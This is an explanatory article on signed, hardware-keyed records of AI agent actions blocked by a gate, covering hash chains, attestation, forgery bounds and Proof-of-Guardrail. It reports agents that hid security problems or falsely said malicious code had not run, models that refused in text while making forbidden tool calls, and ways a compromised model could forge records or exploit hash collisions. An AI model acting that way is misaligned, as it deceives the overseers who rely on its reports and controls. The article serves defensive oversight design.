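# Signed records of blocked AI actions with hardware-held keys

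## What a signed record of a blocked action contains

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of its output acts as commands to do things like run a program, send an email or move money. An operator can place a separate program, called a gate, between the model and the tools. The gate receives each requested action, allows or blocks it under a written policy, and records the decision. A blocked-action record is a signed statement of which gate refused which action, under which policy, and when. Most designs for such records date from 2025 and 2026 and are research prototypes or individual drafts. Some keep the signing key in hardware that the model cannot read.

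The record has to come from a program that the model does not run. A compromised model, meaning one whose outputs serve an attacker or an unwanted aim, can write "transfer refused, over limit" into any log it controls, even if nobody requested a transfer, and can leave out a transfer that went through. Models also leave things out without an attacker's influence. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which a file planted in the agents' workspace ran unwanted code whenever Python loaded it in place of a standard module. A file monitor ran outside the agents' reach. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models, and in 49 of those 62 the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. In three trials the agent reported that the code had not run, though the outside logs for one of them showed 19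 runs.

Adding cryptography to a self-written log does not make its entries accurate. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain, which exposes later edits, to the log of aider, a coding tool that drives a model and records what happens. They then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false entries after they were written. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore advises operators to route consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control, such as a gateway, and to have that component write its own record.

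### A model's refusal and a gate's block

A model refuses by replying in text that it cannot help, whereas a gate blocks a requested action by keeping it from reaching the tool, and either can happen without the other.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields and tried to persuade them to make forbidden calls. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it used forbidden parameters to call the tools that query clinical data and export a regulatory document. Even among runs with an added instruction to check that each call was authorised, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in its reply but also made a forbidden call, so anyone scoring the replies alone would have marked those runs safe. All six models produced such cases.

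In part of the same experiment, a rule-based program called a gate blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. The models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate with or without the gate. A gate in such a setting has many calls to block, and the models' replies are an unreliable guide to which calls it blocked.

Open-weight models show the same split. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that models declined a request after issuing the retrieval call for it at an overall rate of 33.6% across seven models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so some of that gap may come from the wording.

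A blocked-action record documents the gate's decision. It can also cover a request for text, as long as a filter outside the model withholds the answer.

### Hashes, keys and protected hardware

A hash function turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. According to the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the data will very probably change the digest. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, a property called collision resistance.

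A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may hold. The private key, or signing key, produces a signature over a piece of data, and the public key checks that signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the private key can sign, so the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. Signing software often signs a hash of the data, which is shorter than the data itself.

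A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, usually a plug-in card or a box on the network, that creates keys internally and signs with them without releasing them. A trusted platform module (TPM) does similar work for a single computer, often as a small chip on the main board, and also stores hashes of the software the computer loaded at startup. Neither device checks whether the data it signs is true, so key isolation requires that only the intended signing program can read the signing key or get the device to use it.

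An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware protects from the rest of the machine. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes, the processor usually encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which should protect the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. Published attacks have broken that protection in some products. A gate can run inside an enclave and keep its signing key there.

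A measurement is a hash of the code loaded into an enclave, and it identifies what is running. *Airlock* (2026), a research design for confining agents, illustrates why a measurement is needed. Its remote log accepts entries only from the holder of one registered key, so an entry "shows which key wrote it, but not which software." If another program used a stolen key, its entries would look the same.

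An attestation report is a statement, signed with a hardware maker's key, that gives the enclave's measurement and a short piece of data chosen by the code inside. If the gate puts a hash of its public key there, a reader can tie the signing key to the gate's code. RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides attestation among an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that evaluates it and a relying party that acts on the result.

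A hash chain is a sequence in which each record includes the hash of the previous one. If someone edits the fifth record, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the sixth.

### The payment record

In an invented example, a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to 10,000 dollars. Hidden instructions in one invoice cause the agent to request a transfer of 48,000 dollars to an unknown account. The gate compares the amount with the limit, blocks the transfer and creates a record with seven fields.

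| Field | Content | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Hash of the full transfer request | Ties the record to this request and no other |
| Policy hash | Hash of the policy text with the 10,000-dollar limit | Fixes the rules in force at that moment |
| Verdict | Block | Gives the gate's decision |
| Reason | Amount over limit | Points to the rule that applied |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Places the decision by the gate's clock |
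| Sequence number | 2317 | Makes a gap in the numbering visible |
| Previous record's hash | Hash of record 2316 | Links the record into the chain |

The gate first writes the request out as bytes, for instance

`{"amount":48000,"currency":"USD","payee":"7731","payer":"0042","type":"transfer"}`

and hashes them to get the action hash. The exact form matters. An extra space, or the payee placed before the amount, would mean the same to an accountant and give a completely different hash. RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* solves this for JSON, a common text format for data, by sorting the field names and prescribing one way to write each value. Gate and reader then arrive at identical bytes independently.

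The gate hashes the policy text too, and puts the seven fields into one fixed byte order of the same kind. With *a* for the action hash, *p* for the policy hash, H for the hash function and "enc" for the fixed encoding, the hash of the record is

r₂₃₁₇ = H( enc( a, p, verdict, reason, time, 2317, r₂₃₁₆ ) )

The gate sends r₂₃₁₇ to the HSM, which applies the signing key and returns a signature, s = Sign(signing key, r₂₃₁₇). The gate stores the signature next to the record. The model takes no part after making its request.

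A reader who wants to check the record needs the request, the policy text, the record with its signature, record 2316, and the gate's public key from a source the reader trusts. The reader recomputes every hash and runs the signature check. Suppose that someone at the company would like the attempted theft to look smaller, and changes one digit, so that 48,000 becomes 18,000. What fails depends on where the digit changes:

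- If only the stored request changes, its new hash disagrees with the action hash in the record. The signature still verifies, because the record itself is intact.
- If the person also writes the new action hash into the record, the two agree again. Now the record's own hash has changed, and the signature check fails.
- A new signature would cure that, but making one takes the signing key. Someone who did obtain a signature on the altered record would meet the chain next, since record 2318 still carries the hash of the original.

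If a manager raises the limit to 50,000 dollars the following week, the policy hash also prevents them from presenting the earlier block as a malfunction, because the new policy text does not match the hash in the record.

Working prototypes use much the same fields. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a research system for confining coding agents that an attacker may have taken over. A program called a broker acts as the gate and writes a decision record for both refused and allowed requests. Each record contains a sequence number, the decision and its reason, a hash of the parameters, whether the operation ran, and the hash of the preceding record. The broker signs each record and gives the agent's side a receipt containing the record's hash and signature. If the broker cannot write the authorisation record for an allowed operation, the operation does not run.

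*CATP* (2026), a research design for authorisation on a local machine, has a counterpart to the policy hash. Its signed receipt covers a commitment to the policy, a commitment to the action, the decision, the time and an identifier of the signer's key. The software copies both commitments from the entry made at the moment of decision and never recomputes them from the current policy file. This defeats the manager in the example, because a receipt built later from the current file would carry the new limit.

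*aiAuthZ* (2026), another research design, computes each row's hash from the previous row's hash, the sequence number and a fixed encoding of the row's contents. Its checking routine reports whether the first break it finds is a gap in the sequence numbers, a wrong predecessor or an altered row. The design also lets an operator erase the details of old requests. The chain still verifies afterwards because the row hashes cover digests of the details, not the details themselves. A reader can then confirm that the gate refused something but can no longer see what. *aiAuthZ* also notes that, as with every hash chain, someone with enough privilege to rewrite the whole table leaves no visible break unless an outside party, such as a transparency log, holds a copy of the latest hash from before the rewrite.

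### Why a blocked action needs a record

When a transfer completes, the bank debits one account and credits another, leaving a record that the agent did not write and both account holders can see. A blocked transfer changes neither account, so the bank's ledger is the same whether the agent requested 48,000 dollars that morning or requested nothing. Zhao proves in a lemma that if a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, and the auditor's records are identical in both, no sound rule can settle the claim from those records. An auditor therefore cannot determine from the bank's ledger alone whether the gate stopped an oversized payment.

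A false record of a blocked action is harder to detect than most false log entries. If an agent logs an email that it never sent, an auditor can check the mail gateway's log and find no matching entry. If the agent logs that a gate blocked an email, the mail gateway's log will have no matching entry whether or not the claim is true. The auditor then has to rely on who wrote the entry and whether anyone else could have written it. An honest operator has the same difficulty showing a regulator or a customer that a limit works.

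*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a single-author paper from the company Ond Holdings, describes a prototype that attaches a certificate to each action an agent attempts, whichever software runs the agent. The prototype distinguishes four proof states: execution, pending execution, partial execution and non-execution, which covers blocked actions. Wang argues that an action should leave evidence someone can replay even if a gate blocked it, a reviewer paused it or the agent abandoned it, whereas an ordinary log would have no entry. In Wang's test, the prototype handled all 96 cases as intended, including 24 that called for a block, and closed each with a proof. When Wang removed the part that protects the integrity of the evidence, the decisions stayed correct but the share of cases with a closed proof fell to 71%. Wang has not published the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so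 outsiders cannot rerun the test.

Wang's "non-execution proof" is a broader category than a blocked-action record because it also covers cases where the agent stopped on its own and no gate made a decision. Wang does separately label cases where a gate could hold the action before it took effect and cases where the system only imported evidence afterwards. The payment record belongs to the first group. Wang also holds that a certificate can be useful without cryptographic verification of every action. That is reasonable for internal review but insufficient against a compromised model, because any program can compute an unsigned digest of any account of events, true or false. The term "non-execution proof" also slightly overstates what the record shows. The record can show that the gate refused the transfer, but not that the money never moved, since the agent may have had another way to reach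 the bank.

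## Why a forged record fails the check

Editing a stored record makes one of the reader's checks fail. A compromised model might instead try to create a new record, with a valid signature, of a refusal that never happened. Cryptographers assess such threats as a game. They define what the adversary may do and what counts as winning, then work out how likely the adversary is to win.

In the game for blocked-action records, the adversary receives the gate's public key. It can send the gate any requests, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results, and it sees every signed record. It then presents a record and a signature, with a matching request and policy text. It wins if all the reader's checks pass but the gate never issued that record for that request and policy. Presenting a genuine record twice does not win, and the sequence number lets a reader notice the repeat. A false record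 that the gate signed does not win either, because the gate issued it.

Cryptographers judge signature schemes by the same game, with arbitrary messages in place of requests. If no feasible adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning, the scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). "Existentially" means that a forged signature on any new message counts as a win, even if the message is nonsense. A model attacking a gate has less freedom than this definition allows, because it writes only the request. The gate adds the time, the sequence number and the previous record's hash, so the model cannot choose the exact data that the key signs.

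### The bound on forgery

Suppose the adversary wins with a record m\*, whose hash is r\* = H(enc(m\*)). During the game the gate issued records m₁ to m_q, with hashes r₁ to r_q. One can find the cause of the win by elimination:

1. The adversary may have read the signing key or had the device sign data of its own. In that case key isolation failed. Otherwise the device signed r₁ to r_q and nothing else.
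2. If r\* differs from all of those hashes, the adversary holds a valid signature on a value that the key never signed. It has broken the signature scheme.
3. If r\* equals one of them, say r₅, compare m\* with m₅. If the two records differ, two different inputs have the same hash, which is a collision.
4. If the two records are identical, the adversary must have changed the request or the policy text, since otherwise it would be presenting a genuine record. The new text has the same hash as the original, which is also a collision.

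The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

Pr(forgery) ≤ Pr(signature broken) + Pr(collision found) + Pr(key isolation fails)

With a current signature scheme and hash function, the terms for signature forgery and hash collisions are too small to matter in practice. The term for key isolation covers several conditions on the hardware and on who may call it, and no mathematical proof guarantees that it is small. If an operator estimated this term at one in a thousand per year, the total would be about the same, and a longer hash would not noticeably lower the total.

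### Two requests with one hash

A hash function can resist second-preimage attacks but fail against collision attacks. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker looks for a different input with the same hash as one that someone else has already fixed. In a collision attack, the attacker chooses both inputs. Second-preimage resistance would be enough if someone other than the model, such as an accountant, wrote the requests. In an agent system, the model writes them and could look for two with the same hash, so the hash function must also resist collisions.

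Suppose the model drafts two transfer requests, one for $48,000 and one for $18,000, and varies a free-text memo in each until their hashes match. It then sends the larger request, which the gate blocks and records. An accomplice with access to the stored files swaps in the smaller request. The record is unchanged, its action hash matches the smaller request, and the signature verifies, so the attempted theft looks smaller than it was. If the gate also signs approvals, the same trick could make approval of a small payment look like approval of a large one.

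The older hash function SHA-1 failed in this way in 2017, when researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same hash. Their method could not produce a match for a file someone else had already written. A gate can make it harder to prepare two matching requests by putting a fresh random number in front of each request before hashing it, because the model then cannot compute the hash in advance. The gate has to store the number so that readers can repeat the calculation.

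For an n-bit hash, a generic search takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a second preimage but only about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. A collision is easier to find because q hashes form roughly q²/2 pairs, and any matching pair counts. Finding a collision in SHA-256, a common choice with a 256-bit output, therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸.

We can estimate how long that would take using an imaginary computer from *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes placing a signed rule checker between an AI system and the machinery it controls. Each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core processor running at 3 GHz, and each core makes one attempt per clock cycle, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²¹ attempts per second. At this rate, 2¹²⁸ hashes would take 1.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 3.5 billion years. The chance of finding a collision in a single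 year would be roughly 4 in 10²⁰. The estimate overstates the attacker's speed, because real processors need many cycles per hash, but it assumes that nobody finds a flaw in SHA-256 itself.

An ambiguous encoding can produce the same result without any attack on the hash. If the gate wrote the payee and the amount with nothing between them, payee 7731 with amount 48000 and payee 77314 with amount 8000 would both give `773148000`, so one signature would cover both requests. Step 3 of the derivation relied on the unstated assumption that this does not happen.

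The encoding must therefore always produce the same bytes for equal content and different bytes for different content. A canonical form such as JCS meets the first condition. In the payment example, JSON's field names and punctuation meet the second by marking where each value ends. A request in which "amount" appears twice is still dangerous because some programs keep the first value and others the last, so a well-designed gate rejects it.

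### What two published proofs assume

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole agent system. The design, from the company AlphaBitCore, is a prototype that runs on a single machine. The model proposes actions, a gateway signs each decision to allow or deny one, and a separate component, the effector, holds the only credentials that can change anything. A recorder signs every event and links it into a hash chain.

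Their game is broader than the one above. The adversary can query the gateway, the recorder and the permission registries, and it wins by producing any log that passes validation but misrepresents what happened in one of five defined ways. One of these is a denied action that had a lasting effect. In their example, an agent with permission to look up share prices tries to place an order. The gateway signs a denial, and if a trade appears later in the same branch of the log, validation fails.

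Theorem 2 bounds the adversary's chance of winning:

Pr(win) ≤ q_gw · Pr(gateway signature forged) + q_rec · Pr(recorder signature forged) + q_H² · Pr(collision) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here q_gw and q_rec limit the number of accepted gateway and recorder decisions, and q_H limits the number of hashes that tie parts of the log together. The ε terms are the chances of failures in how an operator runs the system. The theorem depends on seven assumptions.

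| Assumption | What must hold | Place in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge gateway or recorder signatures (EUF-CMA) | The two signature terms |
| A2 | The hash function is collision-resistant | The collision term |
| A3 | There is one logical gateway, and its signing root is uncompromised | None |
| A4 | The recorder's signing key stays protected, and its numbering and clock only move forward | None for the key |
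| A5 | The recorder seals an event before each lasting change takes effect | ε_tc |
| A6 | Each step declares everything it depends on | ε_dep |
| A7 | The recorder's clock never runs backwards | ε_clock |

The inequality is true with the multipliers, but they make its guarantee weaker than the one derived above. They are unnecessary because EUF-CMA already allows the adversary many signed examples, and collision resistance already covers a match between any two inputs. With a billion linked hashes, q_H² multiplies the collision term by 10¹⁸.

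A more serious difference is that the shorter bound has a term for the failure of key isolation, whereas Theorem 2 has no term for a stolen gateway or recorder key. Rhodes and Kang assume that neither key is stolen. A compromised gateway could sign a denial of a request that nobody made, and every signature and hash would be correct. The theorem does not protect against such a record, because it involves no signature forgery or hash collision.

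The proof also requires that different sets of fields always encode to different bytes, a condition missing from the list. Rhodes and Kang count a violation of this condition, which they call a "canonicalization collision", as a failure of the hash. But their argument requires a hash failure to yield two different inputs with the same output, and here the inputs to the hash are identical.

Rhodes and Kang tested the validator against injected actions that skipped the gateway and against logs with replaced, reordered or deleted events, running 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every unmodified log. They note that this confirms the mechanism works as built but does not measure its security, because none of the simulated attackers could forge a signature or break the hash links. They also give no values for the ε terms, so an operator cannot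 calculate a total risk from the theorem.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, deal with a different threat, an attack on the record after an accident. Their research system from Duke University assigns responsibility when several agents or robots cause harm together. Each participant signs its own messages. At the end of a fixed period, called an epoch, a recorder publishes a Merkle root, a single hash computed from the hashes of all the messages in that period. The supplement lists four cryptographic assumptions, separate from three in the main text that carry some of the same labels:

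- A1: Signatures are unforgeable under chosen-message attack.
- A2: The hash function is collision-resistant.
- A3: Every attack on the record comes after the epoch's root is public.
- A4: A message with a valid signature counts as the act of the key's holder.

From these, Du and Chen prove that adding forged messages does not change the verdict, and that deleting messages can only widen its stated range of uncertainty. A deleted message's hash stays in the published root, so an auditor can see that a message is missing. Their experiments compared the signed record with a copy that had the same text but no signatures or seals. On the unsigned copy, forged entries shifted blame to an innocent participant in all 450 trials. On the signed record, the same forgeries failed verification and the verdict did not change.

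A2 states that the hash is collision-resistant, but then describes this as an adversary's inability to produce "a second preimage for a committed hash", which is a weaker property. The proof needs collision resistance because a dishonest participant writes and signs its own messages. Without it, the participant could prepare two messages with the same hash, let the recorder seal the first, and later replace it with the second, and both would match the published root.

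A3 excludes anything that happens before an epoch closes. With hourly epochs, no published root would protect the record of a 09:14 block until 10:00. Before then, someone in control of the recorder could delete the record, and the root would show no gap. Du and Chen treat this as a compromise of the live recorder and suggest limiting the damage with short epochs and several copies of the recorder.

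The system can help trace a dishonest signer. If a gate took part as a key holder, any false refusal it signed would pass verification under its name, but an investigator who later proved the refusal false would know which key had signed it. The gate would need its own key, because if only the agents held keys, a compromised model could sign a false refusal itself.

### The claim about infinite intelligence

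*Governable AI* contains the strongest claim for this kind of protection. Wang and colleagues argue that cryptographic guarantees hold at any level of intelligence, provided the mathematical assumptions are valid and the keys do not leak. They write that an AI with "infinite intelligence" could break such a system only by trying every possible key. They define infinite intelligence as complete knowledge, including the system's design and source code, which lets the AI find every vulnerability and compute the best attack.

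The claim is sound if the phrase means only knowledge of the design, since signature algorithms are public anyway, but false if it includes unlimited computation. According to the paper's first axiom, a public key has exactly one matching private key, so an adversary that could test every candidate would eventually find it.

A more realistic adversary has ordinary computers and better mathematics, and has no reason to try every key. Wang and colleagues mention several schemes, including RSA with 3,072-bit keys. RSA is secure only if it is hard to split a large number into its prime factors, and its keys are that long because known factoring methods are far faster than exhaustive search.

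The paper's formal proof cannot settle whether a forged record would fail the check, because two of its three axioms idealise the cryptography. Under one of them, two inputs have the same hash only if they are identical. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 must have collisions, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so security depends on nobody being able to find one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a tiny chance of collision, which they say would never occur in the Earth's lifetime. Yet a deliberate search on their imaginary computer would take about 3.5 billion years, less than the roughly 5 billion their figures imply the Earth has left. The discrepancy has no practical importance, but it shows that collision resistance depends on how much computation a search requires.

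Another axiom treats verification as the inverse of signing, so that applying the public key to a signature returns the original data. This describes textbook RSA, but in Ed25519 and ECDSA, which the paper also mentions, verification takes the data and the signature and returns only a yes or a no. More importantly, the proof covers only signatures made with a private key. It leaves out an attacker who computes a valid signature without one, which is the attack EUF-CMA is meant to rule out. The proof can check the logic of the design if forgery is assumed to be impossible, but it cannot show that a more intelligent adversary would fail to forge.

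The hardware keys in *Governable AI* are also used under easier conditions than a gate's key. They sit in USB devices and sign rule files and the rule checker's code, on terminals that stay offline and switched off between uses. The AI cannot submit text for signing, whereas a gate's key signs records throughout the day, each based on a request the model wrote. *Governable AI* does not use its hardware keys to sign records of blocked commands, and it excludes physical attacks from its scope.

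### How signatures age

Several results from late 2026 show that better mathematics can weaken a signature scheme. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were already deprecated, and that lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Such a forgery belongs to the signature term of the bound, because the forged record would verify even if the HSM kept the key perfectly secret.

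In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes four billion requests and that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.5.

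The number of requests matters for a gate because the adversary in the forgery game can make as many as it has time for. At a thousand signed records per second, four billion requests would take 46 days. At one per second they would take about 127 years, so limiting the rate of requests gives an operator some protection. A rate limit does not protect against factoring, which needs only the public key and yields the private one. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic considers 2,048-bit keys still out of reach for conventional computers.

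A gate built today with a larger RSA key or an elliptic-curve key would withstand these attacks. But a signature has to resist forgery for as long as anyone relies on the record. Someone who breaks the scheme in 2045 could sign a false record dated 12 November 2026, since the date is only one of the signed fields.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat over that period. A sufficiently large one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes how estimates of the required size have fallen. Several years ago, experts thought breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take tens of millions of physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. By February 2026 the estimate was 100,000, and a later result from the company Oratomic put it at 10,000.

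A June 2026 US executive order set a 2031 deadline for moving the digital signatures of high-value systems to post-quantum schemes, which should resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also report that the National Security Agency warned that buying equipment without such protection could force costly hardware replacement later. The warning applies to a gate because an HSM or TPM can sign only with the algorithms it supports.

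Post-quantum schemes are newer, so researchers have had less time to test them. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with the model Mythos Preview, developed an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. If that size is the exponent in the number of steps an attack takes, 2¹²⁸ steps become 2⁶⁴.

In November Anthropic also presented a quantum attack on certain problems about module lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie ML-DSA, a NIST standard for post-quantum signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier ones. The attack matters because scaling the scheme up would add less quantum security than cryptographers had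 believed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also finds that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The gate could sign the payment record r₂₃₁₇ with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key. If readers require both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. CIRG also advises designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, which NIST calls crypto agility. The payment record would then need an eighth field naming the required signature schemes, so that nobody could drop one unnoticed.

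Existing records need protection before their signature scheme fails. Because the records form a hash chain, a new signature on the latest hash covers the entire history, so an operator could protect millions of old records by signing once with a post-quantum key. A forger in 2045 would then have to fit a false record 2317 into a chain whose later hashes were already fixed. An efficient method of finding collisions would not be enough if the forger discovered it only then, because replacing the original record from 2026 would take a second preimage.

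## Proof-of-Guardrail, an attestation for each response

A valid signature from a gate proves little if the gate is not the program its operator describes. People who use an agent over the internet usually cannot check this, because the developer runs the software on a machine they cannot inspect. Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the example of a fictional company, ALICE, whose financial assistant supposedly fact-checks its answers. The company has switched off the fact-checker and told the model to exaggerate the prospects of ALICE stock, but a customer sees only a confident recommendation to buy.

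*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an honest developer to prove that a safety check, called a guardrail, ran. The guardrail can be a fixed rule or a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The system is a research prototype from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California.

Developers often want to keep an agent's prompts and settings private, so the design keeps the agent private and puts the guardrail in a separate public program, the wrapper. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper.

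### One exchange

The wrapper, *f*, starts first, inside an enclave, and the hardware platform computes its measurement, *m*. The developer then loads the private agent into the running wrapper as a secret input. Because the agent arrives after the measurement, it does not affect *m*, and the report discloses nothing about it. An exchange then goes as follows:

1. The user sends an input *x*. In the paper's example, someone asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched crypto token.
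2. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*, which in the example advises against it.
3. The wrapper computes a commitment, d = Hash(x, r), and requests an attestation report containing *m* and *d*.
4. The platform signs the report, and the wrapper returns it with the response.
5. The user checks offline that the signature leads back to the platform's published root certificate, that *m* matches the public wrapper, and that hashing *x* and *r* gives *d*.

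The user needs all three checks. Anyone can rent an enclave and get a genuine signature on a report about their own program, so the signature proves little without the right measurement. The right measurement also lets the user rely on the commitment, because the public code shows that the wrapper hashes the real input and response.

Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, on one rented m5.xlarge server. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the Nitro Hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines on a server, produces the report, and Amazon's own certificate authority certifies the signature. Amazon therefore acts as the hardware maker and also rents out the machine. The gate has no signing key of its own for a compromised model to steal, but the user must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect its keys. Physical attacks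 on enclaves are a further risk.

The user also needs to know which measurement to expect. The developer can publish it, or the user can rebuild the wrapper from its source code and compute it. Only rebuilding shows that the measurement matches code the user can read. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an attestation of secret code cannot by itself show that the code has any particular safety property.

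Sahara AI instructs users to compare a value called PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the applications, PCR1 covers the operating system's kernel and startup files, and PCR0 covers the whole enclave image. A careful user would also compare PCR0, since a modified kernel could interfere with an unmodified guardrail. If the developer starts the enclave in debug mode, all these values are zeros and the report doesn't identify the code.

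The public demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, leaves *x* out of the hash. Its proof for the answer "No" would therefore be valid for any question. AWS's format has an optional field for a random number chosen by the user, which would show that the report was new. Sahara AI's sample report has a timestamp but no such number.

### Tests on OpenClaw agents

Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, with GPT-5.1 as the model. OpenClaw could reach the model only through a small server inside the enclave, so every model call passed through the wrapper. They tested two guardrails. For Llama Guard 3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, they used examples from the ToxicChat dataset. For Loki, which extracts the factual claims from a response and checks them by web search, they used questions from FacTool-KBQA.

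Proof-of-Guardrail simulates a dishonest developer by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100, and the response shown to the user in 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials confirm that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but none tested whether a bad response could get past an unmodified guardrail.

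The enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower, which Jin and colleagues attribute to encryption and network proxies.

| Step | With proof (ms) | Without enclave (ms) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 | 421 | 29.7% |
| Response, ToxicChat | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8% |
| Response, FacTool-KBQA | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation report | 98 | – | – |
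| User's verification | 5 | – | – |

The averages add up to about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5 for a response with a Llama Guard check, and about 23 seconds instead of 18 for one with a fact check. The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but the average of all four rows is 30%. These percentages are rough because individual times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds for the ToxicChat responses.

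The server cost 0.192 dollars an hour, 18.5 times the 0.0104 dollars for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is roughly 140 dollars a month instead of 8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the whole runtime in memory, including its own Linux kernel. For a company that lets an agent pay invoices, 140 dollars a month is a minor expense.

The prices are this low partly because the wrapper called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside services instead of running them itself. The measurement therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine service, but the user has to trust that the service runs the advertised model.

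*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had earlier put the model inside a Nitro enclave. Its research prototype proves that a model got a particular score on a safety benchmark and that a user is talking to the same model. Llama 3.1 8B had to be compressed to fit into memory. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Jin and colleagues consider their own design more flexible because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested and does not have to run a full audit again.

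### Whether the check was right

Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples, but 26% of those it accepted as factual were not factual. A response that a guardrail wrongly accepted would still come with a valid attestation report.

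Llama Guard does worse on agent runs. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), the same version caught 40% of unsafe OpenClaw runs and 10% of unsafe runs by Codex, a coding agent. A large general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 88% and 79%. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports a wider gap between two small guard models. On one set of agent runs, Qwen3-Guard caught 11% of the unsafe ones and AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B caught 96%. A developer could attest either guard with an equally valid signature. The user can tell from the wrapper's code which guard the developer chose, but needs separate test results to know how well it works.

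Guards also block actions they should allow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes guards that give too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context and overlook the user's authorisation. A correctly signed record of a blocked payment could therefore concern an invoice that the company owed.

A malicious developer can also cause errors on purpose. Users can verify the guardrail only if its code is public, so the developer can study it for weaknesses. A response that gets past the guardrail still gets a valid proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way. Requiring a better guardrail makes this harder, but the design cannot rule it out.

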